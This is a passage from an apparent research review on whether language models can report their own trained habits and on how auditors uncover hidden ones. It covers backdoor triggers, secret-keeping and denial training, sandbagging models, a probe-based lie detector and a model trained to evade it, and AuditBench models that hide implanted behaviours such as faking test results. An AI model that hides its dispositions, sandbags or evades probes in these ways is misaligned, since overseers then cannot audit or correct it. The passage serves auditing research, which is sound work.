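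*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) replies with a case about a sleeping person. An experimenter takes the sleeper's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly say whether they have a fever, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that takes the same or less computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge of the situation.

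Song and colleagues also repeated the elephant test with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. Song and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can sometimes introspect, and cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of special access in larger models after fine-tuning.

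The risk-trained models do rather well by this standard. An outsider would have to watch several gambles to be fairly sure of a model's attitude to risk, whereas the model can describe it in one word. But a stored sentence saying "I am risk-seeking" would seem to meet it too, because outsiders don't have that sentence. Special access is therefore a separate requirement from grounding, which the stored sentence may lack. The thermometer reading is grounded in the fever but gives the patient no special access.

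An auditor may want to know whether an easier method would work as well as asking the model about itself. When the model's answer reflects only a generic picture of AI, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general, since both avoid much of the flattery in the model's self-reports.

### The candidates against seven cases

In the table, "yes" means that the condition predicts a correct report, and "no" means that it doesn't. A tick marks a prediction that the results support, a cross marks one that they contradict, and ± marks one that holds for only some models. A question mark means that none of the experiments discussed so far tested the prediction.

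| Disposition | Result | Concept | Salience | Direction | Location | Single pass | Generic picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | Reported | yes ✓ | yes ✓ | yes ✓ | ? | yes ✓ | no ✗ |
| Insecure code | Mostly reported | yes ✓ | yes ✓ | yes ✓ | ? | yes ✓ | no ✗ |
| Arbitrary trigger, absent from the prompt | Not named | no ✓ | depends on the measure | no ✓ | ? | no ✓ | no ✓ |
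| Five preference weights | Reported by GPT-4o and the largest Qwen3, not by smaller Qwen3 models | yes ± | yes ± | yes ± | only if early ✓ | yes ± | no ± |
| Position bias | No test | yes ? | no ? | yes ? | ? | no ? | only if the bias is typical ? |
| Verbal tic | No controlled test | yes ? | depends on the measure ? | yes ? | ? | unclear ? | only if the tic is well known ? |
| Hidden goal behind many behaviours | Lens showed related words, but no test of self-reports | yes ? | yes ? | unclear ? | ? | yes ? | no ? |

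The two traits are poor tests because four of the candidate theories make the same correct prediction about them. Triggers are a better test. Models couldn't name a trigger that was a nonsense string, which has no concept attached to it, or one that was the year 2024, which does. An available concept is not enough to make a trigger reportable, but the direction of the question explains both failures.

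The salience theory makes no clear prediction about triggers. The divergence is about 1.0 nats when SUDO is in the prompt, twice that of the gambling example, but close to zero over ordinary use, so a defender of the theory could make either result fit.

Location is the only candidate that separates the Qwen3 models that report their weights from those that don't. This is weaker evidence for it than the tick suggests, because Atkinson and colleagues devised the hypothesis to explain that difference. The experiment in which they froze layers in advance is better evidence, though it covers only one kind of preference.

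The choice of cases is biased against the generic picture. Researchers trained the models in the first four rows to be unusual, so a description of typical assistants was bound to be wrong about them. Such a description is more accurate for tendencies that come from ordinary training, such as giving in to a user who insists.

Position bias would be the most informative case to test next. The concept and direction theories predict that a model can report it, because text about language models discusses it and the question follows the same order as the training data. The salience and single-pass theories predict that a model can't, because each choice reveals little about the habit and a question about it contains no list of options.

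### One chain, or a list of things to check

Most of the conditions fit into a sequence. Training has to change the model enough to leave a usable trace. The question then has to activate that trace early enough for later layers to process it, and those layers have to turn it into words, perhaps through the J-space. Finally, the model must not give a learned "No" or a stock description of AI assistants instead.

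The direction and single-pass conditions are largely the same in this sequence. When an auditor asks for an unknown trigger, the question runs opposite to the direction the model learned, and nothing in the prompt activates the behaviour.

The sequence isn't always necessary. Reasoning before answering can get around late storage, and sometimes the wrong direction. A trait stored late may not need the later layers if it directly makes the model more likely to output the word that names it. A model with none of these links can still be right by describing a typical assistant. The sequence therefore applies at most to immediate answers that draw on the model's own disposition.

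Even there, it is closer to a checklist than a theory. We can attribute any failed report to some link, so it predicts nothing. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring or setting the links before they ask the model for a report. They already control the order of the examples and which layers they train, and they can compute the divergence from the original model. The Jacobian lens might show whether a relevant word becomes active while the model reads the question. For example, they could check whether "risky" appears in a risk-trained model before it answers, and whether "SUDO" stays absent in a backdoored one.

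We could also test whether the links depend on one another. Suppose researchers train 16 copies of a model to mention whales in response to a trigger, one for each combination of four choices: whether the trigger is classical music or an arbitrary code, whether the training includes reversed examples, whether the adapter covers early or late layers, and whether training stops at a large or small divergence. They ask each copy, without letting it reason first, when it talks about whales. If the conditions form a chain, only the copy that meets all four should answer correctly. If copies that meet three do nearly as well, the conditions can compensate for one another and don't form a chain.

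## Unable to say or trained not to say

A model may meet every condition for reporting a habit and still not report it, because training can also teach it not to. Suppose the shop's model gives refunds more readily to angry customers than to polite ones. When the shop asks the model whether it treats any customers differently, it replies that it treats everyone alike. This wrong answer could come about in at least four ways.

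- Absent: nothing in the computation that produces the reply carries information about the habit. Something in the weights must cause the refunds, but the habit may exist only as the sum of small reactions to individual emails.
- Out of reach: the network holds the information, but the parts that compose answers can't use it. It may sit too late in the network, as Atkinson and colleagues suspect of some preferences, or the link may run only from angry emails to refunds.
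- Withheld: the information reaches the parts that compose answers, and the model leaves it out or contradicts it.
- Script: training has taught the model a stock reply to questions about itself, which it gives whether or not the reply is true.

The reply is the same in all four cases, and asking again will probably produce it again. The last two, scripts and withholding, are easy to confuse. A script is triggered by a kind of question, so an unusual question may get past it, whereas a model that is withholding a particular piece of information should avoid revealing it however the question is phrased. A model can also give a scripted reply when it has no answer to report, in which case removing the script yields only a guess.

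The table gives the result we would expect from each test if it worked perfectly. The last column assumes that the model does have the information behind its script.

| Test | Absent | Out of reach | Withheld | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer possible answers | Chance | Often correct | Chance or below | Stock reply |
| Ask about AI agents in general | General knowledge | General knowledge | General knowledge | General knowledge in place of the stock reply |
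| Set a task that needs the information | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Train the model lightly to report | Fails | May succeed | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read the information from the network | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds if the information is active |
| Ask a checkpoint from before any training against disclosure | No report | No report | Report | Report |

### Stock denials

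Kutsyk and Zieliński suspect that a fine-tuned model asked about its habits falls back on claims such as "I am helpful and harmless". They argue that long character training has made these claims so strong that one newly learned habit is unlikely to displace them.

Experiments with injected concepts give more direct evidence of learned denial. Removing the direction associated with refusals made Gemma detect injections about six times as often, with some extra false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports similar results in four other models. It also reports that detection rose sharply after fine-tuning on answers that affirm having thoughts instead of denying it. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to decline such exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better.

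Reluctance may not explain every case in which a model fails to report an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest two other reasons why signs of detection fade in a model's last layers. Pretraining text may contain few AI systems that claim to introspect, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model gives "no" as the safe answer. They did not test any of the three explanations directly.

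*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) examines how models deny having preferences and experiences, using 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", responded to it, and then described and rated what the activity had been like. Models denied having experiences at the end of 52% to 63% of the conversations they had begun by denying preferences, compared with 10% to 16% of the others. DeTure attributes this to stable denial training. But the first denial was still in the context window at the end, so the model may have stayed consistent with it. A few models that nearly always deny, mostly from the Qwen 3.5 family, also account for part of the gap.

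The models that changed their answers are better evidence of a script. Kimi K2.5 denied having preferences in 2.5% of conversations but denied having experience in the closing survey of every conversation. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 5% and 85%. We would expect this if certain kinds of question set off a stock reply. The study is by a single independent researcher and relied on another language model to label the answers. More importantly, nobody knows whether a denial of experience is false, so it can't serve as an example of a missing report in the way that denying a preference that shows up in the model's choices can.

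Censored facts avoid that difficulty because researchers can check whether a model's answers are true. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open models whose Chinese developers train them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, Qwen3 models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones. A model is unlikely to guess details such as the symbols people use to remember the protests, so the models had the information and could access it at least sometimes.

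The share of truthful answers rose most reliably when the model continued plain text without the chat format, was shown examples of truthful answers, or was fine-tuned to be honest about unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning examples didn't cover the censored topics, so they can't have supplied the facts. The models could also classify their own false answers as false nearly as well as an uncensored model could. This is evidence that they could access the information, since they could use it when the question took another form.

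None of the methods removed every false answer. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the methods may work less well on facts that a model never reveals.

### Changing the question

Given a multiple-choice question about its habits, a model that can't name a habit may still recognise a description of it, while a model that is hiding the habit can choose another option. But a model that knows nothing should get about 25% of four-option questions right, so one that consistently avoids the correct answer and scores well below that must have some information about which option to avoid. One of the models in Dingeto (2026), *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, had learned to hide its ability unless the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, it answered 11% of the questions correctly.

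Even a score below chance shows only that information about a disposition affected the model's answers, not that the model is withholding it. Atkinson's smaller Qwen3 models tended to report the opposite of their preferences, though nobody had trained them to hide anything. An auditor also needs many questions to tell 11% from 25%, and a single habit may not provide enough.

Asking a model about AI agents in general can get past a scripted denial, but the answer may not be about the model itself. *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models misuse tools under pressure. When asked about any named model, the models always denied that it would, and their predictions about themselves had zero correlation with their behaviour. The correlation rose to .26 when the question was about AI agents in general, and to .21 when the models had to choose which of two situations would lead them to misbehave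 more often. Something was evidently suppressing an informative answer, but the answer to the general question was a forecast about AI systems, which an auditor could have got from another model.

Blandfort and Pawar also used a list experiment, a survey technique for embarrassing questions. Respondents say only how many statements on a list apply to them, so no single answer is an admission. If models were misreporting to avoid an admission, this format should have made their reports more accurate. It didn't, although the experiment was large enough to detect an improvement. Blandfort and Pawar concede that changing the incentives can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. If the reports don't change, the model may lack the information, or it may be withholding it for a reason that the new incentive doesn't affect.

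### Secrets that a model uses

A task that requires a piece of information can show whether a model has it without asking the model to report it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another followed encoded instructions but wouldn't reveal them. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. All three did far better than the original models on tasks that required the secret, and about as well as the original models did with the secret written in the prompt.

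The researchers then used a smaller model as an auditor. They told it what kind of secret to look for and had it guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without help from an elicitation method. The most effective method was to begin the audited model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. A variant had the audited model write the user's next message instead of its own. With these two methods, the auditor found the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

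When the auditor asked for the secret word directly, almost no method got the models to reveal it. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the models revealed it more often when the researchers combined the same methods with a request for it in another language. This is closer to withholding than to following a script, because the suppression applies to the information itself.

The gender model's denials look more like a trained response than an inability to answer. Readouts from inside the network also helped the auditor, but less than writing the start of the model's answer did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is active in the network only some of the time. So even if an auditor finds no trace of a habit while the model is denying it, the model may still have information about it.

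As a control, the researchers took the same readouts from the original models, which lacked the secrets. These readouts gave the auditor no useful help, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. In an earlier draft, the readouts looked unrealistically effective on the secret-word models because narrow training had biased those models' internal activity towards the secret.

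The secrets are simple, and each comes from a single round of fine-tuning. Guessing the gender correctly is also weaker evidence than finding the encoded instruction, since there were only two answers to choose from. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets without any special method, and that secrets learned through more complex training may be spread more widely through the network and harder to extract.

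### A lie detector for recognition

Dingeto's method adapts a forensic technique called the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime, such as the stolen object, among plausible alternatives. A guilty person may react more strongly to the true detail even while denying knowledge of it.

In place of the suspect's reaction, Dingeto uses a model's internal activity at the last token of each possible answer. Take a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For question $q$ with $k_q$ options, let $x_{q,j}$ be the activity for option $j$ and $c$ the correct option. The direction that marks recognition is

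$$w=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\left(x_{q,c}-\frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j\ne c}x_{q,j}\right),$$

the average difference between the right answer and the wrong ones. For a new question, the method picks the option whose activity lies furthest along $w$.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to answer wrongly. The method still picked the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer. It also worked on models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. It picked the right answer 85% of the time for a model that hid its ability until it saw a trigger, and 63% of the time for one that imitated a weaker model. Adding the direction at a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the model seems to use the signal when it answers.

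The results were very different after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. In a Gemma model that had unlearned one set of subjects, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions it had never been able to answer. In one of the models that other researchers had put through unlearning, recognition fell only from 91% to 51%. The method seems able to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that no longer has it, at least when the unlearning is thorough, but it can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

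In practice, Dingeto flags hidden knowledge by comparing the option the model recognises with the answer it gives. This version of the method needs a checkpoint from before the model learned to hide anything. It ranked a hidden answer above an unknown one 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. A model can learn to evade the method. When Dingeto trained one to hide the internal signal as well as the answer, recognition fell to the level for unknown questions, though the model could still answer when given its trigger.

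All the questions were about facts, from general knowledge to biology and cybersecurity. An auditor could give the shop's model the options "angry customers" and "polite customers", but a direction learned from exam questions may not respond to a correct statement about the model itself.

### What a successful readout rules out

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that information about a habit is absent, a 30% chance that it is out of reach and a 10% chance that the model is withholding it. We can leave out scripted answers, since a model could have one in any of these cases. A readout finds the habit 90% of the time if the information is out of reach or withheld, and 10% of the time if it is absent. If the readout finds the habit, Bayes' rule gives new probabilities of about 14% for absent, 64% for out of reach and 21% for withheld. If it doesn't, they are about 93%, 5% and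 2%.

| Cause | Before the readout | If it finds the habit | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 60% | 14% | 93% |
| Out of reach | 30% | 64% | 5% |
| Withheld | 10% | 21% | 2% |

Finding the habit is strong evidence that the information is present. But the information was three times as likely to be out of reach as withheld before the readout, and it still is afterwards:

$$\frac{P(\text{withheld}\mid\text{found})}{P(\text{out of reach}\mid\text{found})}=\frac{0.9}{0.9}\times\frac{0.1}{0.3}=\frac13.$$

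The readout raises the probability of withholding only by lowering the probability that the habit is absent, which makes inability more probable too. More successful readouts of the same kind would never raise the probability of withholding above 25%. An auditor who finds a habit inside the network therefore doesn't have enough evidence to conclude that the model was lying about it.

Two models in Dingeto's study, both modified by other researchers, illustrate the problem. One answers properly only when given a password, so it is withholding. The other was treated with circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts the internal states behind unwanted answers, and is arguably closer to having knowledge out of reach. Recognition was 93% in the first and 90% in the second.

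The rates in the example are also optimistic. For the trigger model, Dingeto's method found the right answer for 85% of hidden answers and about 30% of unknown ones. With those figures, a success would lower the probability of absence only from 60% to about 35%. A test of ability can average over hundreds of questions, but a test for a single habit may have only one question and its paraphrases.

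To tell withholding from the out-of-reach case, an auditor needs a test that succeeds at different rates in each. Writing the start of the model's answer may be such a test. Suppose it works 90% of the time if the model is withholding the habit, 20% if the information is out of reach and 10% if it is absent. A success after the successful readout would then raise the probability of withholding from 21% to 57%. Results from Cywiński's models support only the first rate, and only for two of the three kinds of secret. Estimating the second would require models that hold information they can't report but weren't trained to hide.

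### Present in the network, missing from the answer

The models tested in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) may be such models. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights and asked them whether their computation had changed. He also included sham trials, in which he altered nothing. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' answers ranked real changes above shams 50.07% of the time. A statistical test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points, which is a stronger result than failing to find one.

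The information was nevertheless in the network. Linear probes trained on the same internal activity could tell whether there had been a change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. The probes made no errors at the deeper layers Ferrara tested, up to the last one before the answer. A model fine-tuned to report such changes got all 100 real trials and all 100 sham trials right, on directions not used in its training. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words.

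That conclusion leaves open whether the models can't report the changes or have been trained not to. Nobody had trained these models to hide alterations to their activity, so deliberate withholding seems unlikely. But a scripted answer would also break the link between a model's internal state and its words, and Gemma's learned "No" shows that chat training can produce such a script. One Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, as a model following a script would. Its stated confidence still varied and was lower after real changes, so ranking trials by confidence separated real changes from shams 64.7% of the time. Some information about the changes had therefore reached the output, but not the yes-or-no answer that an auditor would read.

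Light training doesn't settle whether a model was unable to report something or trained not to either, because it can unblock an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. Ferrara's fine-tuned model may have learned to read a signal that it previously couldn't put into words. Casademunt's honesty training is easier to interpret, since it covered other subjects and the models had sometimes told the truth before the training.

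Kutsyk and Zieliński also distinguish methods that recover suppressed knowledge, which assume that the model sometimes reveals it, from methods that train a model to describe its behaviour, which don't assume that it knows anything. They use the second type. They take the difference between the model's activity on its fine-tuning data and on neutral text as the direction of the learned behaviour, then train an adapter that keeps this direction active while the model completes sentences about what is unusual in its replies. Using a random direction instead produced no reports, so the content of the reports came from the learned behaviour. This suggests that the information was present but inactive when the model answered ordinary questions about itself, and that an outside intervention was enough for existing mechanisms to describe it.

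The method doesn't show whether the model would otherwise have hidden the behaviour, and it requires the fine-tuning data. An adapter can also make a model report habits it doesn't have, as happened with some earlier introspection adapters, so a new report is weak evidence until someone has checked it against the model's behaviour.

### Asking an earlier checkpoint

If a model reported a habit before it was trained against disclosure and stopped afterwards, but still has the habit, the later training is probably the cause. The model could access the information before, so it is probably now withholding it or repeating a trained script. If the earlier checkpoint doesn't report the habit either, it is more likely that the information is absent or that the model can't access it, and a readout can help to distinguish those two cases. Comparing checkpoints is therefore most useful for distinguishing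 information the model can't access from information it was trained not to report, where readouts are less useful.

Finding the right checkpoint is hard. A base model, which has had no chat training, has learned few stock denials, but it may also claim things too readily. Gemma's base version often answered "yes" when asked about injections, but it couldn't tell whether there had been one. Comparing its answers with the chat model's few "yes" answers would wrongly suggest that chat training had suppressed a real ability. For each checkpoint, the auditor has to ask the same questions of a version without the habit being tested and count only the difference between the two versions' answers.

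Training that teaches denial may also teach accurate reporting. The preference training that enabled OLMo to recognise injections also brought its false alarms close to zero. So there may be no checkpoint that can report accurately but has never learned to deny. Lindsey's Claude variants suggest a better comparison, between two chat models that differ mainly in how much refusal training they had.

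The model must also have learned the habit before it was trained not to disclose it. If the shop's model learned the habit and the nondisclosure from the same set of emails, no earlier checkpoint has only the habit. The shop could instead fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the refund emails, leaving out whatever taught the model to claim that it treats everyone alike, and ask that copy the same question.

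## Which harmful dispositions questioning would miss

The tests for concealment begin with a habit the auditor already suspects. An auditor who receives a newly fine-tuned model often has no particular habit in mind and can only ask something like "Is there anything unusual about how you behave?" To give a useful answer, the model has to pick out its odd habit from everything it could say about itself.

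Without help, models describe their own habits badly in response to open questions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models of 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights known habits and then asked them such questions. At every size, fewer than 10% of the answers described the habit. Gemma, by contrast, called itself risk-seeking every time Bozoukov's group asked. The two studies tested different habits, but they also asked different kinds of question. A question about lotteries specifies the situation to consider, whereas an open question mentions neither the situation nor the behaviour. The perfect scores for risk-seeking therefore show what an auditor could confirm by asking about a suspected habit, which is much more than an auditor would discover through open questions.

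Larger models may admit more when asked. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, implanted 14 concerning behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and the copies often admitted them when asked directly. The researchers then trained the copies not to, because auditors would learn little about models that don't readily admit their behaviours by testing models that do.

### Training a model to report

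Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that makes models name their hidden topics, but it barely helped models report news they had learned. They tested it on copies of a small Qwen model, each trained on 100 news stories about one event and asked to state the headline behind them. The topic adapter scored 1.25 out of 5 on headlines, compared with 4.76 on topics. An adapter trained on headlines scored 4.22 on headlines and 1.22 on topics. Models with no adapter scored 1.00 on headlines and 1.21 on topics, so neither adapter helped much with the other task.

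Such an adapter helps only an auditor who knows what kind of habit to expect. Goel and colleagues attributed this limitation to their small, uniform training set. Shenoy and colleagues used larger models and far more varied habits to train what they call an introspection adapter in four steps.

1. They made separate copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned each to have a known habit. The full set has 682 copies in eight categories, including quirks, backdoors, harmful roles and habits that appear in only 6% to 15% of the training examples.
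2. They wrote a first-person description of each habit, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead", and paired it with many open questions.
3. They trained a single adapter on all the copies at once, so that each copy would answer the questions with its own description.
4. They applied the adapter to copies they had held back, had a language model score the answers for accuracy, and trained the adapter to prefer the better answers. This was meant to discourage invented habits.

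The third step minimizes

$$\mathcal L(A)=-\mathbb E\left[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ the weights that give copy $i$ its habit, $A$ the shared adapter, $x$ a question and $y$ the correct description. The sign $\oplus$ means adding an adapter to a model. Only $A$ changes during this step. It is the same for every copy, so it can't store a list of which copy has which habit, and it can lower the loss only by making the answer depend on the copy's own weights. The answer might still depend on some side effect of the training data. To make that less likely, the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations and examples with the wrong trigger.

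On habits that the adapter had not seen, the rate of correct descriptions rose to 37.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% for the largest. When Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for the largest model on one category of habit, 20.5% of answers about new habits were correct, compared with 64.4% when they trained on seven. But the new habits came from the same general collection as the training habits. On AuditBench's models, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped improving.

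### What the adapter finds on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 models in AuditBench by making four for each of 14 behaviours. They trained half the models on conversations that show the behaviour and half on invented documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to make the models less likely to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines each model 16 times with a given tool and makes ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeds if another language model judges any of the guesses to be right.

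With only a chat window, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% with their adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads the model's internal activity. The current version of AuditBench narrows that lead, reporting 58.0% for a method in which a helper model writes many openings and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. The 59% and 58.0% come from separate evaluations, so the remaining gap could easily be noise. *LoRAcles* (2026) claims the best results on AuditBench without questioning the audited model. Its method trains other language models to read an adapter's weights and answer questions about them.

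Averages also hide how much the difficulty depends on how the model learned its behaviour. Across AuditBench's own tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations, as the shop's model learned from emails, and whose training had explicitly penalized admitting the behaviour. On that group, no tool beat the plain chat window by more than 2.1 percentage points.

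Without the investigator, the introspection adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. Requiring only one correct description is a generous standard, and the grading is also generous, since it accepts "I sandbag on math problems" from a model that deliberately underperforms only on number theory.

Models describe a behaviour correctly more often when it is new. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours: giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and hard-coding expected test results to fake solutions to programming problems. When they added the behaviour after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of answers described it, compared with 8% and 10% when the original model had the behaviour throughout the adapter's training. Without an adapter, no answers described it.

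If an auditor asks ten questions and the answers are independent, a habit that appears in 22% of answers would turn up at least once 92% of the time ($1-0.78^{10}$), and one that appears in 8% would turn up 57% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise the true description among the others. The older habits in this experiment also came from fine-tuning, so a habit that a model picked up in pretraining or months of mixed training might be even harder to bring out. Anthropic, whose fellows programme produced the work, presents the adapters as a promising way to audit frontier models, but a developer auditing its own flagship model would mostly be looking for older habits.

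### False reports

Models with an introspection adapter rarely answer that they have nothing to report. When a model had none of the kinds of habit in the adapter's training set, it still tended to claim one, and the original Llama model did so most often. One common false claim was that the model plays down medical emergencies.

Kutsyk and Zieliński counted false reports on eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no implanted behaviour. With an introspection adapter, 59% of answers described a distinctive behaviour that didn't match what the model had learned. Accuracy varied widely between similar behaviours. When a model had learned to work French phrases into its English replies after a French cue, at least one of its five answers to every question was right. When a model had learned to switch entirely to French on a trigger, every answer was wrong, and at least 99% of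 them confidently named some other behaviour. Retraining the French-phrase habit with a different adapter size and settings cut the score from 100% to 10%. An auditor can't tell in advance which of these cases a new model will resemble.

Their own method, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), trains a new adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. On average it brought out the right behaviour for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. It gave answers that were false in the same sense 29% of the time. Human raters checked a sample of the automatic labels, and by their ratings false answers fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, not the factor of 2 that the automatic labels gave.

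An auditor who has the fine-tuning data could read it, so SAR is most useful when the model has learned something broader than the examples in that data. One model was fine-tuned only on wrong answers to trivia questions. An automatic judge classed 420 of its 500 answers with SAR as describing a general habit of saying false things. But across the models tested, human raters agreed with the judge on only about 30% of the reports it classed as general.

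False reports weaken true ones. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to two models that a team working with the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that had no such habit. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, one such claim raises it only to

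$$\frac{0.10\times0.330}{0.10\times0.330+0.90\times0.158}\approx 19\%.$$

Asking the same model a hundred times would measure its rate of claims more precisely, but wouldn't show how much that rate varies among ordinary models. The researchers had no harmless fine-tuned Llama models for comparison, and they warn that their adapter may have responded to something else the underperforming models shared with the adapter's training set.

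Narrower questions may help. Another version of the adapter, whose training also included yes-or-no questions, was right more than 90% of the time when asked whether the model had a specific behaviour. An auditor could use open questions to collect candidate behaviours, then yes-or-no questions to discard some of them.

### Does the adapter reveal knowledge or install a skill?

The adapter is identical for every copy, so any accurate difference between two copies' reports must come from the copies. The knowledge is therefore in the model before the adapter is added. The remaining dispute is whether the model already had a way to put that knowledge into words or the adapter supplied one.

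Shenoy and colleagues think their adapters bring out a latent ability, partly because very small adapters work. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed vector at layer 20 more than doubled the untrained rate, even though a single vector can't add much new computation. The researchers also used the logit lens on a model that had learned to add a caution label to every sentence. Without the adapter, words related to hazards and protective gear appeared inside the network but faded before the last layers, and the adapter kept them present to the end. This was one habit in one model, but it is consistent with the gates that suppress reports of injected concepts. Atkinson and colleagues' largest model also learned to report preferences without any training in reporting, so models can evidently develop this ability by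 themselves.

In other results, the adapter seems to have learned to give only a limited range of answers. It described the underperforming models in the format of its own training examples, with claims such as "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", though these models had no password. When Shenoy and colleagues added harmless roles to the training set, average accuracy on AuditBench's misaligned models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that training on many harmless models biased the adapter toward harmless answers.

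The two sets of results are compatible if the adapter both puts the model into a state in which its existing knowledge reaches the output and teaches it what sort of answer to expect. The expectation is the bigger problem for an auditor, because the model may describe an unfamiliar habit as the nearest familiar one. Singh and colleagues point out that models trained to predict themselves may also work out internally what they would reply and base their answer on that. A model doing this could report a habit that is always active, but a habit that needs a trigger would not appear in the imagined reply. That would explain why adapters often name a behaviour but almost never the condition that triggers it, though nobody has shown that adapters work this way.

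### Broad traits and side effects

Questioning works best on broad traits, with or without an adapter. It can still miss harm that remains after retraining, as it did with Vaugrante's smaller models.

Questioning is also much weaker when nobody meant to instil the trait. For example, a company that fine-tunes a support assistant on ordinary conversations may want to know whether the assistant now refuses fewer dangerous requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had published for their own purposes. They gave 1,523 harmful requests to each model and to the original it was fine-tuned from, scored every response from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully compliant), and calculated the difference in average score for each of 13 subjects, such as fraud or cyberattacks.

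They then asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. Without an adapter, the Qwen3-14B models set aside for testing were right 12.9% of the time, well below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. A model could score this low by giving nearly the same answer whatever had changed. With an adapter designed for the task, accuracy rose to 72.6%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6%. On new models and new subjects together, the adapter scored 56.3%, compared with 48.4% for the most common answer. For Gemma models, the adapter's lead over the most common answer was less than one percentage point. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did about as well as the adapter overall. The adapter's main advantage was that it could describe the change in words, much better than the models could without it.

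### Behaviours under rare conditions

An auditor who asks about a conditional behaviour may learn the behaviour but be misled about the condition. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that both kinds of adapter often produced reports with the right behaviour but a made-up trigger, such as a user saying hello in Spanish. When Shenoy and colleagues audited models covertly fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, the adapter's reports usually revealed the compliance but not the input condition that triggered it.

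Knowing a behaviour without its trigger still helps auditors, because they can score prompts by how strongly they produce the behaviour. This turns an open-ended search into the kind Shen's group used to recover triggers.

A disposition can go unnoticed even when the condition that triggers it is ordinary. One AuditBench behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. Any conversation about the right bill would have shown it. But using only the chat window, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs on the models that had learned it from documents and had the milder training against admitting it.

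### Aggregate biases

Adapters have barely been tested on habits that no single output reveals. The closest examples in Shenoy and colleagues' training set are rules of choice, such as always buying the cheapest home, which a model can state. The set has no examples of a weaker tendency, such as buying the cheapest home 62% of the time when 50% would be unbiased. It does include quirks that appear rarely, but each occurrence is easy to see, as when the model adds an invented time of day to a reply.

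Such biases can do a lot of harm, because lending, hiring or refund decisions that each look reasonable may add up to discrimination. An auditor who asks the model about its bias is likely to get a policy statement or an estimate that makes it look fairer than it is.

### Conduct over long tasks

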